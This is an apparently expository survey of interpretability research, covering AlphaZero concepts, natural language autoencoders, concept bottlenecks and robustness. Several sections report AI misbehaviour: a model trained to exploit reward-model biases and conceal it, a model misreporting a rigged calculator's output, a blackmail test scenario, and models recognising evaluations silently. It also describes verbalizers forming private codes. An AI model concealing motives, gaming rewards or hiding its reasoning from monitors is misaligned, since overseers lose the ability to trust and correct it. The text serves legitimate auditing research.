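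The researchers first tested whether each concept could be taught. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the right move in positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on others. This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the candidate directions. To check whether a remaining concept was new to people, they tried to rebuild its direction from patterns in AlphaZero's activations, first on its own games and then on games between humans. They kept the concept only if AlphaZero's games gave the better reconstruction, which removed 27 per cent of the remaining concepts.

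The four grandmasters were all current or former world champions. Each first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. They never received a name or description for any concept. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
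| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. Results improved for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and got worse for 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which seems too small, because thirteen whole-number changes with this pattern and total have a standard error of at least 0.32 if the concepts are independent. With a standard error of 0.32, the average would still be more than two standard errors above zero.

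A bigger problem is that nobody knows what caused the gain. When the researchers taught earlier versions of AlphaZero, they trained some on random positions for comparison, and these learned much less. They made no such comparison for the grandmasters. Seeing a dozen strange solutions may simply have prompted the grandmasters to look for strange moves, although Schut and colleagues think players at this level would be less susceptible to this. The new puzzles may also have been easier, since each stage had only about four per concept. The researchers call the study a proof of concept.

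The players' comments suggest that they learned something. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and only then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king just enough that White could give up the queen a few moves later and come out ahead. Anyone who knows chess can follow this explanation of a single position. It is much harder to state what the position has in common with others that illustrate the same concept, and Schut and colleagues admit that the connection may not be clear. The grandmaster who studied this concept nevertheless improved from zero correct answers out of four to two out of four.

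### Can people understand whatever networks learn?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that people can understand the algorithms by which neural networks generalise. They call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, and argue that explaining networks by their internal mechanisms is hopeless unless it is true.

Their account of understanding gives the conjecture some appeal. On this account, understanding a set of observations means having a compact explanation from which one could reproduce them or predict new ones. Regularities make such an explanation possible, and a network that does well on new inputs must have found some in its training data, whereas one that has only memorised random labels need not contain any. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi also point out that a compressed computer file is compact without helping anyone understand its contents. The conjecture requires explanations that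 people can understand, and compression alone doesn't guarantee that.

The conjecture is compatible with much of what Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim say. People might lack a concept today and still be able to learn it, as the grandmasters apparently did. The disagreement is about whether some of the concepts that help networks succeed will remain impossible for people to learn, however well they are taught.

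The conjecture as stated is hard to refute, because one can always blame a failure on poor teaching or too little time. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves hold that whether an explanation is good depends on the concepts people start with, what they want to do and how much precision they need. A fair test would have to fix these in advance, for example by giving experts in a subject a hundred hours to learn to predict a network's answers on new inputs within a stated margin of error.

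Some existing evidence favours the conjecture. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found many human chess concepts in the activations of AlphaZero, which had never seen a human game. A network can therefore arrive at human ideas without learning them from people. But the study compared the network with human concepts, so we can't tell from it how much else the activations contained. The later study did look for other concepts, but it kept only those that another network could learn from a few examples, so its success is little evidence about the 97.6 per cent that the filter removed.

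The most direct evidence against the conjecture would be a pattern that networks reliably learn from examples and use successfully on new inputs, but that people cannot learn from the same examples despite good teaching and long practice. The design of the AlphaZero study could reveal such a pattern. A network had passed the test on all 13 concepts, but the grandmasters did no better on 5 of them after studying the solutions. That could easily be chance, since there were only about four puzzles per concept at each stage. Repeating the test on those five concepts with more puzzles, more time and a comparison group would help show whether people can learn them.

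Non-robust features may already be an example. They help networks classify new photographs, but the known ones look like noise to people. If they are mixtures of many nameable features, as Gorton and Lewis suggest, they would not refute the conjecture, but their explanation might be very long.

Matching a network's answers is also easier than understanding its algorithm. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's own standard of faithfulness requires an explanation's steps to match those inside the network. A grandmaster may find AlphaZero's move by entirely human reasoning, so the chess results are better evidence that people can acquire a network's knowledge than that they can understand how it works.

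## Translating activations into text

A feature label describes what one direction responds to across many texts. Many features can be active at once at a single token, so describing what a language model has computed there would take many labels. Some researchers instead train a second language model to read the whole activation and describe it in ordinary sentences.

### Answering questions about an activation

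An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about an activation, such as "What language is this text in?" The training examples need correct answers, so researchers take activations from conversations whose properties they already know. For instance, if a user has asked an assistant to include a paradox about quantum mechanics in its next reply, researchers can pair an activation from that conversation with a question about what the assistant will do.

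In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained oracles of this kind and found that rewording a question could shift their scores by about 10 per cent in either direction. The oracles also confidently invented answers. In a test about bypassing electronic locks, one explained the model's answer with an unrelated theory about memorable brand names. Part of the problem is that an oracle can guess from the question itself. If asked whether the activation represents the user as Russian, it might answer "yes" because the question makes that plausible, whatever the activation contains.

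### Describing an activation well enough to rebuild it

The natural language autoencoder, which is the main subject of the same study, needs no questions and no known answers. It is a pair of models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation h and writes a text z. The reconstructor receives only z and tries to rebuild h. Training minimises the average of

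‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the reconstructor's output. Researchers first scale every activation to length 1.

The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt to describe a vector, with a placeholder token where the vector belongs. The activation h replaces that token's embedding, and the verbalizer writes four or five short passages. The reconstructor, which has only the layers up to the one that produced h, takes these passages as input. A learned affine map then converts the reconstructor's activation at the last token into an estimate of h.

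Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the quality of the guesses as the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (average of ‖h − R(z)‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always outputs h̄, regardless of the text, scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. For example, if always outputting h̄ has a mean squared error of 0.8 and the reconstructor has an error of 0.2, the fraction is 0.75.

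An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never been given such an activation in place of a word. So the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's language model, read texts cut off at a random point and list the features most important for predicting what came next. They trained the verbalizer to write these summaries from the activation at the cutoff, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. After this warm start, the fraction is typically 0.3 to 0.4.

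Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbalizer for texts that let the reconstructor recover h accurately, while the reconstructor keeps learning from those texts. The fraction reached 0.6 to 0.8 in the autoencoders that the study evaluated for three Claude models. For the 27-billion-weight version of Gemma 3, raising it from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.

The formula doesn't require the text to be readable. In some early runs without the warm start, the verbalizer drifted into garbled text even as reconstruction improved. The warm start and a penalty for moving too far from its style keep the output in English. To look for hidden codes, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. Each change lowered the fraction only slightly, so the reconstructor appears to rely more on meaning than on exact wording.

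### Editing a description to change the model

If a description captures something the model uses, changing the description should suggest a way to change the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this with a rhyme. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". The verbalizer's description of the activation at the line break, before the model began the second line, mentioned a rabbit several times.

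The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" throughout the description, "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They gave both versions to the reconstructor, took the difference Δ between the two results, and steered the model at the line break:

h → h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

When α was 0.5 or more, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit" and most often ended it with "mouse" or "house" instead. The edit worked about half the time. Some of the other lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat".

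A direction built from a text about mice may only make the word "mouse" more likely. Another experiment avoids this problem. The researchers told Opus 4.6 that even numbers would earn a reward, and a user then asked for an odd number. The model nearly always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered with the difference between the two versions, odd answers became more common than after steering with a random vector. The edit mentions no numbers, so it can't have worked by making particular numbers more likely. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt and did not seem to occur in the public version of the model.

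Both edits show that the reconstructor can turn a change of wording into a direction that affects the model, but not that the rest of the description was true. The description in the rhyme experiment also attributed the words "Wearing my white jacket" to the text, which doesn't contain them.

Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested verbalizers on vectors with a known right answer. They added and subtracted the activations for three words to form analogies such as "king minus man plus woman", for which the answer is "queen". Across four open models, 80 to 87 per cent of the descriptions contained the answer when the activations came from the words themselves, and hardly any contained the subtracted word. For some analogies, the verbalizer never produced the answer from the third word's activation alone,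 but 77 to 82 per cent of its descriptions of the combined vector still contained it. The descriptions therefore depend on the vector's content, at least when that content is a single common word.

### From a strange reply to faulty training data

The most convincing use of the method was in investigating why early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the model replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka. The descriptions referred to Russian well before the word "vodka", and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". When the model replied in Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish, the descriptions also kept mentioning the language of the coming reply and hardly mentioned other foreign languages.

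The references appeared before any plausible cue, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that the training data contained prompts translated into English alongside replies left in the original language. They searched the data and found such pairs. The researchers had to think of this explanation themselves, but the descriptions led them to it. Anyone with access to the faulty data can inspect this evidence without trusting the verbalizer.

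The researchers checked another case with an attribution graph. Opus 4.6 had to use a calculator rigged to return 492 instead of 491, and it reported 491 as if the calculator had produced it. According to the descriptions, the model had worked out 491 beforehand and relied on that answer. The graph supported this, showing that the earlier answer influenced the reply more than the calculator's result did.

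### Does the model recognise a test?

Safety tests are less informative if a model behaves well only because it has recognised them as tests. Sometimes a model mentions in its reasoning that a scenario looks like a test, but it might represent this without mentioning it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such cases in Opus 4.6's responses. They picked 50 random tokens from each response and had the verbalizer describe the activations at those tokens. They counted the response as "aware" if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test or evaluation.

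*Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of the method, reports that the measure flagged 26 per cent of responses on a standard set of programming problems and 16 per cent in a test of whether the model would take destructive actions while coding. It flagged fewer than 1 per cent of ordinary conversations with users. In the destructive-coding test, the model never mentioned being tested.

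These percentages measure how many responses had at least one mention of a test among 50 descriptions, not how strongly the model believed it was being tested. If each description had an independent 0.6 per cent chance of mentioning a test, 26 per cent of responses would be counted. The measure can also miss explicit statements. In a scenario that gave the model a chance to blackmail an engineer, the measure flagged fewer responses than the number in which the model openly wrote that it might be in a test. Sampling only 50 tokens from responses thousands of tokens long might explain some of the misses, but even descriptions of tokens right next to such a statement did not mention a test.

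The researchers put more weight on changes in the measure. It rose when they steered the model towards a representation of being tested and fell when they steered it away. They also rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to sound more like real requests. The measure fell or stayed the same in every one, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) accept that some state of the model tracks the difference between tests and real use. They argue that these results don't show that the state is a belief about being tested, because a representation of artificial wording or of a familiar benchmark format would change in the same way. Some descriptions support their point. In one that was counted as aware, the only sign of awareness was a remark that the text was consistent with the format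 of a well-known benchmark. An experiment could better distinguish these possibilities by comparing real requests that look artificial with tests that look natural. The original study partly did this by including real conversations flagged for harmful content, which superficially resemble safety tests.

### Looking for a hidden motive

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the method on an auditing benchmark with a known answer. They used a version, based on Claude Haiku 3.5, of a misaligned model that Marks and colleagues had deliberately trained in 2025. This version had learned from invented documents that reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training, share 52 biases. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of them, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to conceal that it was doing so.

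An auditing agent based on another Claude model then questioned it and examined its activations. The agent succeeded if it discovered that the odd behaviours had a common cause: the model knew of these biases and was exploiting them. With a natural language autoencoder but no access to the training data, the agent succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time, according to Anthropic. Without an autoencoder, it succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to write a recipe with chocolate in it and found a description of this as a known bias of reward models.

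The improvement is large in relative terms, but the agent still failed in at least 85 per cent of attempts, and several of the researchers' choices helped it. The autoencoder read a layer where earlier research had found a feature for reward-model bias. Text from autoencoders for a later layer mentioned particular biases but not reward models, and an auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. The researchers also changed the scoring rules to give credit for evidence from inside the model, which they thought the older rules undervalued. When the agent could search only the data from the first stage of training, which included the invented documents, searching alone worked well and the autoencoder added nothing. When it could search all the training data, it mostly searched the later stages, and the autoencoder raised its success rate.

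The verbalizer also began as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights already contained what that model had learned from the invented documents. A mention of reward-model bias might therefore come from the verbalizer's weights, triggered by information about chocolate in the activation. The mention would be useful to an auditor either way, but only a mention that came from the activation would show that the model was representing the bias while it wrote the recipe.

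Blasi Núñez and colleagues examined models trained to hide a secret word. They subtracted the original model's activation from the trained model's activation on the same input and had the verbalizer describe the difference. The descriptions revealed the word for most of the models. On models that had become broadly misaligned after training on bad advice, the method did better than a baseline that did not use the model's internals, but worse than the best existing methods for comparing two models.

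### Why good reconstruction does not make each sentence true

Verbalizers often confabulate, meaning that their descriptions include details with no basis in the model's input text. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage does not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's theme were more often true than claims about names or quotations, and that claims repeated in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more often true than isolated ones.

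Šekrst and Geld explain that reconstruction may fail to expose false claims because a sentence can identify an activation without correctly describing what the activation does. Their example is a description stating that the state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough to reconstruct the activation. If so, deleting the second would not lower the score. Replacing it with the false claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only as far as the new words move the reconstructed vector.

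The original study contains a partial test of this. Deleting true claims from descriptions harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones did, so there is some pressure to make true claims. But deleting false claims related to the topic did more harm than deleting unrelated false ones. Šekrst and Geld take this as a sign that the score rewards closeness to the right region of activation space, and that true claims do well because they are usually closest. All the deleted claims were about the text the model was reading rather than what the model was doing with it, which is what an auditor most wants to know.

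Reconstruction can also fail to reward a true and informative claim. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) show that the lowest average error any reconstructor can reach with a text z is

2 − 2‖μ(z)‖

where μ(z) is the average of all the activations that z could be describing, and both the activations and the guesses have length 1. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The average of the four is zero, so the lowest error is 2. The description "horizontal" rules out two of the four, but left and right also average to zero, so the lowest error is still 2 and the verbalizer gains nothing by writing it.

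A reconstructor can score well without any description of the activation. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained one on only the last 12 tokens of the text the model had been reading. It explained 0.64 of the variance, which is within the range of the original autoencoders. A verbalizer could therefore score well by quoting the end of the text, which would tell a reader nothing new.

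### Dingeto's audit

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, measured how much reconstruction depends on individual claims. He took a publicly released autoencoder for Qwen 2.5, an open model with 7 billion weights, and collected 1,517 specific claims from its descriptions of web texts. Another model rewrote each description so that one claim became false and everything else stayed the same. Dingeto then compared the reconstruction scores before and after. The score is

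(cos(R(z), h) − c₀) / (1 − c₀)

where c₀ is the average cosine when descriptions and activations do not belong together. It is 0 at chance level and 1 for a perfect match.

The unaltered descriptions scored 0.84 on average. Reversing a single claim lowered the score by more than 0.05 for only 2.1 per cent of claims. The share was 4.2 per cent with a threshold of 0.02 and 1.6 per cent with a threshold of 0.10. A different rewriting model often changed more than the one claim, which made the apparent dependence on single claims about seven times as high. Paraphrasing whole descriptions lowered the score only to 0.75, but masking all the content words lowered it to 0.04. The reconstructor therefore relies on the gist of a description and rarely on any single detail.

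Dingeto calls the 2 per cent a lower bound because the reconstruction score is not very sensitive. In a control, he added possible topics to the descriptions and ranked them by the score. This recovered a topic he knew was in the activation, but only 28 per cent of the time. If reversing claims missed real dependence equally often, the true share would be about 7.5 per cent. This estimate is rough because the control tested topics rather than details, but it suggests that the main finding would hold even after a large correction.

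The audit shows that a good score for a whole description gives almost no support to any particular detail in it. It does not show that 98 per cent of the claims were false, because a claim can be true even if the reconstructor does not use it. Many of the details may not have been available in the activations. When Dingeto trained simple probes on the activations, their accuracy on specific facts was about a third of their accuracy on the gist, after correction for guessing.

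In small experiments with artificial stories, he found that a description could contain false details and still score highly. One story was about Mia, who was in a forest with a compass. The verbalizer placed her at a market with a mirror, and its description scored 0.94. Reversing "market" or "mirror" lowered the score, so the reconstructor was using these false words. The two models had evidently developed a private code in which the wrong words conveyed useful information. Such codes appeared in all five runs with standard training. A reconstructor trained separately hardly relied on the coded words, though it still relied on the true ones.

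The paraphrasing tests in the original study might not detect a code like this, because a French translation of "market" still means "market". Giving the descriptions to an independently trained reconstructor is a better test. Dingeto did not find such codes in the released autoencoder, and he attributes its failures mainly to details missing from the activation. He proposes fixing this by training the explained model itself so that chosen content stays readable.

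### Attempts to reduce confabulation

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims in the explanations stayed roughly level during training. Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three smaller open models and found that the rate rose as reconstruction improved. To measure it, they had a language model split each explanation into separate claims and compare them with the text the explained model had read. The explanations also became more useful over the same period, as measured by how many questions about the text another model could answer from them.

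In one example, the text gives a singer's stage name as Jonn Hart and his real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly indicates that the text is about someone's real name, but it gives three invented names, the first of which is "Kristopher Ellis".

Lek and colleagues suggest a different reward, called Flow-NLA. The reconstructor receives the description and a copy of the activation with random noise added, and has to remove the noise. In the example of the four directions, a noisy activation might look about equally close to "right" and "up". The description "horizontal" now helps, because it rules out "up". The table shows the percentage of claims that the text contradicted or did not support.

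| Model | Released autoencoder | Retrained in the usual way | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion weights | 92.6 | 83.7 | 71.9 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion weights | 83.1 | 77.8 | 60.8 |
| Apertus 1.5, 8 billion weights | none released | 81.3 | 72.8 |

Two larger released autoencoders scored about 76 per cent. Flow-NLA kept most of the gain in usefulness, but well over half of its claims still had no support. These figures probably overstate the problem somewhat, because descriptions often include guesses about what comes next. The judging model had only the text up to the activation, so it could count a correct guess as unsupported.

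Bazzani and Mossing trained the verbalizer to make fewer false claims. They gave it activations from several layers and a summary of activations from earlier tokens. For the last 50 of 550 training steps, they also used a language model to reward true claims and penalise false ones. The descriptions became substantially more accurate, and most other abilities did not suffer, but the verbalizer became worse at detecting concepts that the researchers had added to the activations.

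Applying the same reward throughout training made the descriptions vague. For a text about a Korean language programme, the ordinary verbalizer described a Korean club at Loyola University in Chicago, which the text did not mention. The verbalizer trained for accuracy throughout gave a safer but less informative description, an academic event "involving Korean language or cultural participation". The reward also didn't cover claims about the model's inner state, because the judge could not check them. A verbalizer could therefore become much more accurate about the text without improving its account of the model's reasons.

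Scores on all of Bazzani and Mossing's tests improved over the first 100 steps of reinforcement learning. After that, the verbalizer kept getting better at revealing secret words, but it got worse at revealing how a model had solved a mathematics problem and when the author of a passage had lived, even though reconstruction was still improving. The researchers suspect that details useful for rebuilding the activation gradually displaced details useful to an auditor.

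Some of their results also favor the method. Qwen3, the model they studied, predicted a writer's age group, native language or historical period more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself. The activations held information that the model could not produce when prompted. But Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model, was far more accurate than Qwen3 when given only the text, so a capable auditor may need the descriptions less.

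### Predicting the effect of a changed prompt

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested whether such tools help explain behaviour that nobody planted. They collected surprising responses from ordinary prompts, edited the prompts and measured how often the behaviour recurred. In one case, Gemma 3 had to explain a small program that picks random numbers. It misstated the range of the results in 26 of 30 responses when the program's two inputs were called "max" and "min", but in 1 of 30 when they were called "a" and "b".

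An agent based on Opus 4.8 read the original conversation and judged whether a proposed edit would change the behaviour. An edit counted as having an effect if it changed the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as having no effect if the change was at most 15 points. Some agents could also consult an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder up to five times.

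None of the three tools improved the agents' predictions for either of the two models studied. The result was the same with agents from other companies and with prompts meant to help the agents get more out of the tools. The agents did use the tools' output, which sometimes led them to the right answer but about as often misled them or left out what mattered.

The descriptions usually mentioned both the thing edited and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. Among edits that changed the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's text stated that one caused the other in only 0.6 per cent of cases. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that an activation at one token might contain little information about what the model would do with a different prompt.

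This is consistent with the auditing benchmark, where the agent needed to find one concept that the model had learned and was concealing, and a single mention could be enough. To predict the effect of an edit, an agent needs to know which of several things in the prompt the behaviour depends on, and the conversation already contains good clues. The study also barred the agents from experimenting on the model, because an agent that could run the edited prompt would not need to predict the result. In practice, an auditor can both make predictions and run experiments, and may benefit from a tool that suggests which edits to try.

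### From hypothesis to evidence

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading descriptions for recurring themes, using them to form hypotheses, and testing those hypotheses by other means. Šekrst and Geld agree, but object that the tests are missing where they matter most. Nobody can directly observe whether a model believes it is being tested, and there is no record of a deceptive model's motives in real use.

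The objection is right that a hidden motive can't be checked directly, but an auditor can still test predictions that follow from it. If a description suggests that a model adds chocolate to recipes because it expects a reward model to like chocolate, the auditor can work out what else a model with that motive would do and check whether it does so on new prompts. Each correct prediction makes the motive more likely, provided that a simpler explanation, such as many chocolate recipes in the training data, would have predicted something else.

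Šekrst and Geld set three conditions for treating a description as evidence. First, there must be a check that could prove the description wrong and that the verbalizer could not have learned to pass during training. Second, reports should separate the words that identify an activation from the words that state what it does, so that readers can see which of them the reconstruction score supports. Third, the standard should be higher when a mistake would be more serious. A known error rate may be enough for someone deciding where to look next, but in an audit, a claim about what an activation does should pass an experimental test before it is recorded.

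They also propose an experiment based on the rhyme that takes little work. A researcher changes only the clause about what the activation does, then reconstructs an activation from each version of the text. If the two reconstructions are the same, the score is not evidence for the clause. If they differ, the researcher can steer the model with the difference and see whether its behaviour changes as the clause predicts. If it doesn't, the result would be hard to interpret, since even the rabbit edit worked only about half the time. Any predicted change would need to be compared with the effects of random vectors, and could still come from a route through the network that the model does not normally use.

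Drawing conclusions from what a description leaves out is riskier still. Šekrst and Geld worry that a regulator might clear a model because the descriptions contain no sign of a bad motive. In the blackmail scenario, the verbalizer's description left out a suspicion that the model had written in plain English a few tokens away.

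## What explainable networks cost in performance

Researchers can build a network to be easier to explain from the start, rather than look for an explanation after training. Ilyas and colleagues argued that meaningful and faithful explanations are impossible without changing the training. But restricting what a network can learn may cause it to make more mistakes, or to need more weights, data or computing time to reach the same accuracy.

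### When a simple model is enough

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate. Her main evidence comes from tables of data whose columns already have a clear meaning, such as a person's age or number of previous arrests. She argues that when the columns are well prepared, a short list of rules or a simple weighted sum usually predicts about as accurately as a neural network.

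Rudin's best-known example concerns COMPAS, a commercial program that some American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. Its formula is secret. Rudin and her colleagues used a program to find a short list of rules from records in Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. It is about as accurate as COMPAS, and a judge could apply it without a computer.

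Rudin argues that many different models often fit the same data almost equally well, and that a large collection of good models is likely to include a simple one. This is reasonable to expect, but no theorem guarantees it for a particular task. Rearrest is also hard for any method to predict, so a complicated model has few extra patterns to find.

She also objects to explaining a complicated model after training, arguing that a simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases, because if it always agreed with the model, nobody would need the model. Her argument holds for explanations meant to reproduce everything the model does, but a partial explanation can be true without doing so. A defendant still has good reason to want the whole rule the model follows.

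Rudin's case is strong for tables with meaningful columns. It is harder to make for photographs. The brightness of one pixel means nothing by itself, so somebody has to supply the concepts.

### Predicting through named concepts

A concept bottleneck model first predicts a list of named concepts and then uses only that list to choose a label:

ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ)

Here x is the picture, ĉ holds one score per concept, and ŷ is the predicted label. Koh and colleagues introduced the modern version in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). For photographs of 200 bird species, they used 112 concepts, such as wing colour or beak shape. If the model mistakes a black wing for a brown one, a person can correct that score, which may change the label.

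An ordinary network misclassified 17.5 per cent of the test pictures of birds. A bottleneck model misclassified 19.9 per cent when Koh and colleagues trained g and f together, and 24.0 per cent when they trained them separately. On X-rays of arthritic knees, the bottleneck models did at least as well as an ordinary network. The concepts were signs that doctors look for when grading these X-rays, such as bone spurs and narrowed joints, so the bottleneck discarded little information relevant to the grade.

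Information that the concept names don't describe can still pass through the bottleneck, which is called leakage. Suppose a model has one concept, "floppy ears", and must tell Labradors from beagles, which both have floppy ears. If 70 per cent of the pictures show Labradors, a model that learns only whether the ears are floppy can be right at most 70 per cent of the time. But g outputs a score between 0 and 1, and training g and f together may lead g to give Labradors 0.91 and beagles 0.92. A reader sees only that both breeds have floppy ears, while f uses the second decimal place to tell them apart.

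In general, if c is the true list of concepts, no rule that uses only c can be right more often than

Σ_c max_y P(y, c)

where P(y, c) is the share of pictures with label y and concepts c. Any accuracy above this limit proves that information is getting past the names. Accuracy below the limit doesn't rule leakage out, because the concept scores may contain both mistakes and hidden information.

When the two parts are trained separately, f can't learn a code, because it is trained only on the concept values that people assigned. The extra errors in the bird experiment could therefore mean that joint training benefited from leakage, or that a separately trained f handles mistakes in the concept scores badly. A bottleneck that works as labelled probably raises the error rate on this dataset by between 2.4 and 6.5 percentage points.

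Later studies found the problem in practice. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei et al., 2021) showed that concept scores can carry information about the label beyond what their names describe. A score can also come from the wrong part of the picture, as in the bird classifiers that Tomczyk and colleagues tested. A small reported loss in performance is therefore convincing only if someone has also checked for leakage.

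Language models add a further difficulty because they need many concepts. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to classifying and generating text. The bottleneck models were about as accurate as ordinary fine-tuned ones at tasks such as deciding whether a review is positive or which topic a news article covers. As with the knee X-rays, a modest list of concepts covers most of what the label depends on in these tasks.

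To write text, a model has to predict every next word, including names, punctuation and grammar. Sun and colleagues therefore placed unnamed neurons beside the named ones and trained them not to carry the named concepts. People can use the named neurons to detect a topic or steer the model towards it, but much of the information about the next word passes through the unnamed neurons, so an explanation that lists only the named concepts leaves it out.

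### The price of robustness

Adversarial training, which needs no list of concepts, steers a network away from fragile patterns in the hope that the remaining ones are closer to what people see. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues proved in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) that for some data such training must reduce accuracy, regardless of the size of the network or the number of training examples.

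The data have two equally common labels, y = +1 and y = −1. One strong feature, x₁, equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. The other d features are weak, each equal to ηy plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, where η is small.

With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the strong feature is right 95 per cent of the time, while each weak feature has the right sign only about 51 per cent of the time. The average of the weak features has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right more than 99 per cent of the time. An attacker who can change every feature by 2η = 0.06 can move that mean to −0.03y, which makes the sign wrong more than 99 per cent of the time but barely changes the strong feature.

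The theorem covers every possible classifier. Call it a conflict when x₁ points to one label and the weak features come from the distribution for the other. Let β be the probability that the classifier sides with x₁ in a conflict, and let α be the probability that it answers against both when they agree. Without an attack, the weak features always come from the distribution for the true label, so

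error = pα + (1 − p)β

An attacker who shifts each weak feature by 2η makes them look exactly as they would for the wrong label. With probability p, x₁ still points to the true label, and the classifier is right only if it sides with x₁. With probability 1 − p, everything points to the wrong label, and the classifier is right only if it answers against everything. So

accuracy under attack = pβ + (1 − p)α

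If the ordinary accuracy is at least 1 − δ, the first formula is at most δ. Multiplying it by p/(1 − p) gives pβ + αp²/(1 − p). Since p is at least one half, that is no smaller than pβ + (1 − p)α, and therefore

accuracy under attack ≤ δp/(1 − p)

With p = 0.95 and δ = 0.01, the limit on accuracy under attack is 0.95 × 0.01/0.05 = 19 per cent. Conflicts make up 5 per cent of ordinary cases, so a classifier with 1 per cent error can follow the strong feature in at most a fifth of them. Under attack, conflicts make up 95 per cent of cases, and the classifier gets at most a fifth of those right. For a classifier with 96 per cent ordinary accuracy, the limit is 76 per cent. A classifier that uses only the strong feature scores 95 per cent with or without the attack.

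The result assumes that p is below 1, that the weak features follow the stated distribution, and that the attacker knows the label and can change every feature by at least 2η. It also assumes that the data contain no other clue that is both accurate and robust. Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge that people may classify real pictures accurately and robustly, in which case networks lose accuracy because of what they learn rather than because of the task.

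The theorem doesn't cover explanations, and its example shows that a rule can be readable without being robust. "The average of these 10,000 numbers is positive" explains the example's fragile rule completely and faithfully in ordinary words. Robustness and readability go together more often for photographs, but that is a finding about pictures and human eyesight and doesn't follow from the theorem.

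### What robust image classifiers lose in practice

Tsipras and colleagues also measured how adversarial training affects accuracy on real images. With handwritten digits and a weak attack, accuracy on unaltered images was 99.4 per cent, compared with 99.3 per cent after ordinary training. Adversarial training even improved accuracy when there were few training examples. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, training against an attacker who could change each pixel value by up to 8/255 of its range greatly reduced accuracy on unaltered images.

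Much of the performance loss has since disappeared. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson et al., 2024) used larger networks and many computer-generated training images. The table gives results for the same dataset and the same limit on how much each pixel can change.

| Training | Accuracy, unaltered images | Accuracy, attacked images |
|---|---|---|
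| Ordinary, 2018 | 92.2% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, 2018 | 79.6% | 41.9% |
| Adversarial, 2024 | 93.7% | 73.7% |

The 2024 network also faced a stronger set of attacks, so it improved more than the table shows. On unaltered images, it is more accurate than the ordinary network of 2018. The best ordinary networks of its own time are a fairer comparison, and they get more than 99 per cent right, so robustness still lowers accuracy by several points. It also takes a lot of computing. Bartoldson and colleagues predict that accuracy under attack will level off near 90 per cent. They found that people also scored only about 90 per cent, because some attacks had changed a picture so much that it no longer clearly showed the original object.

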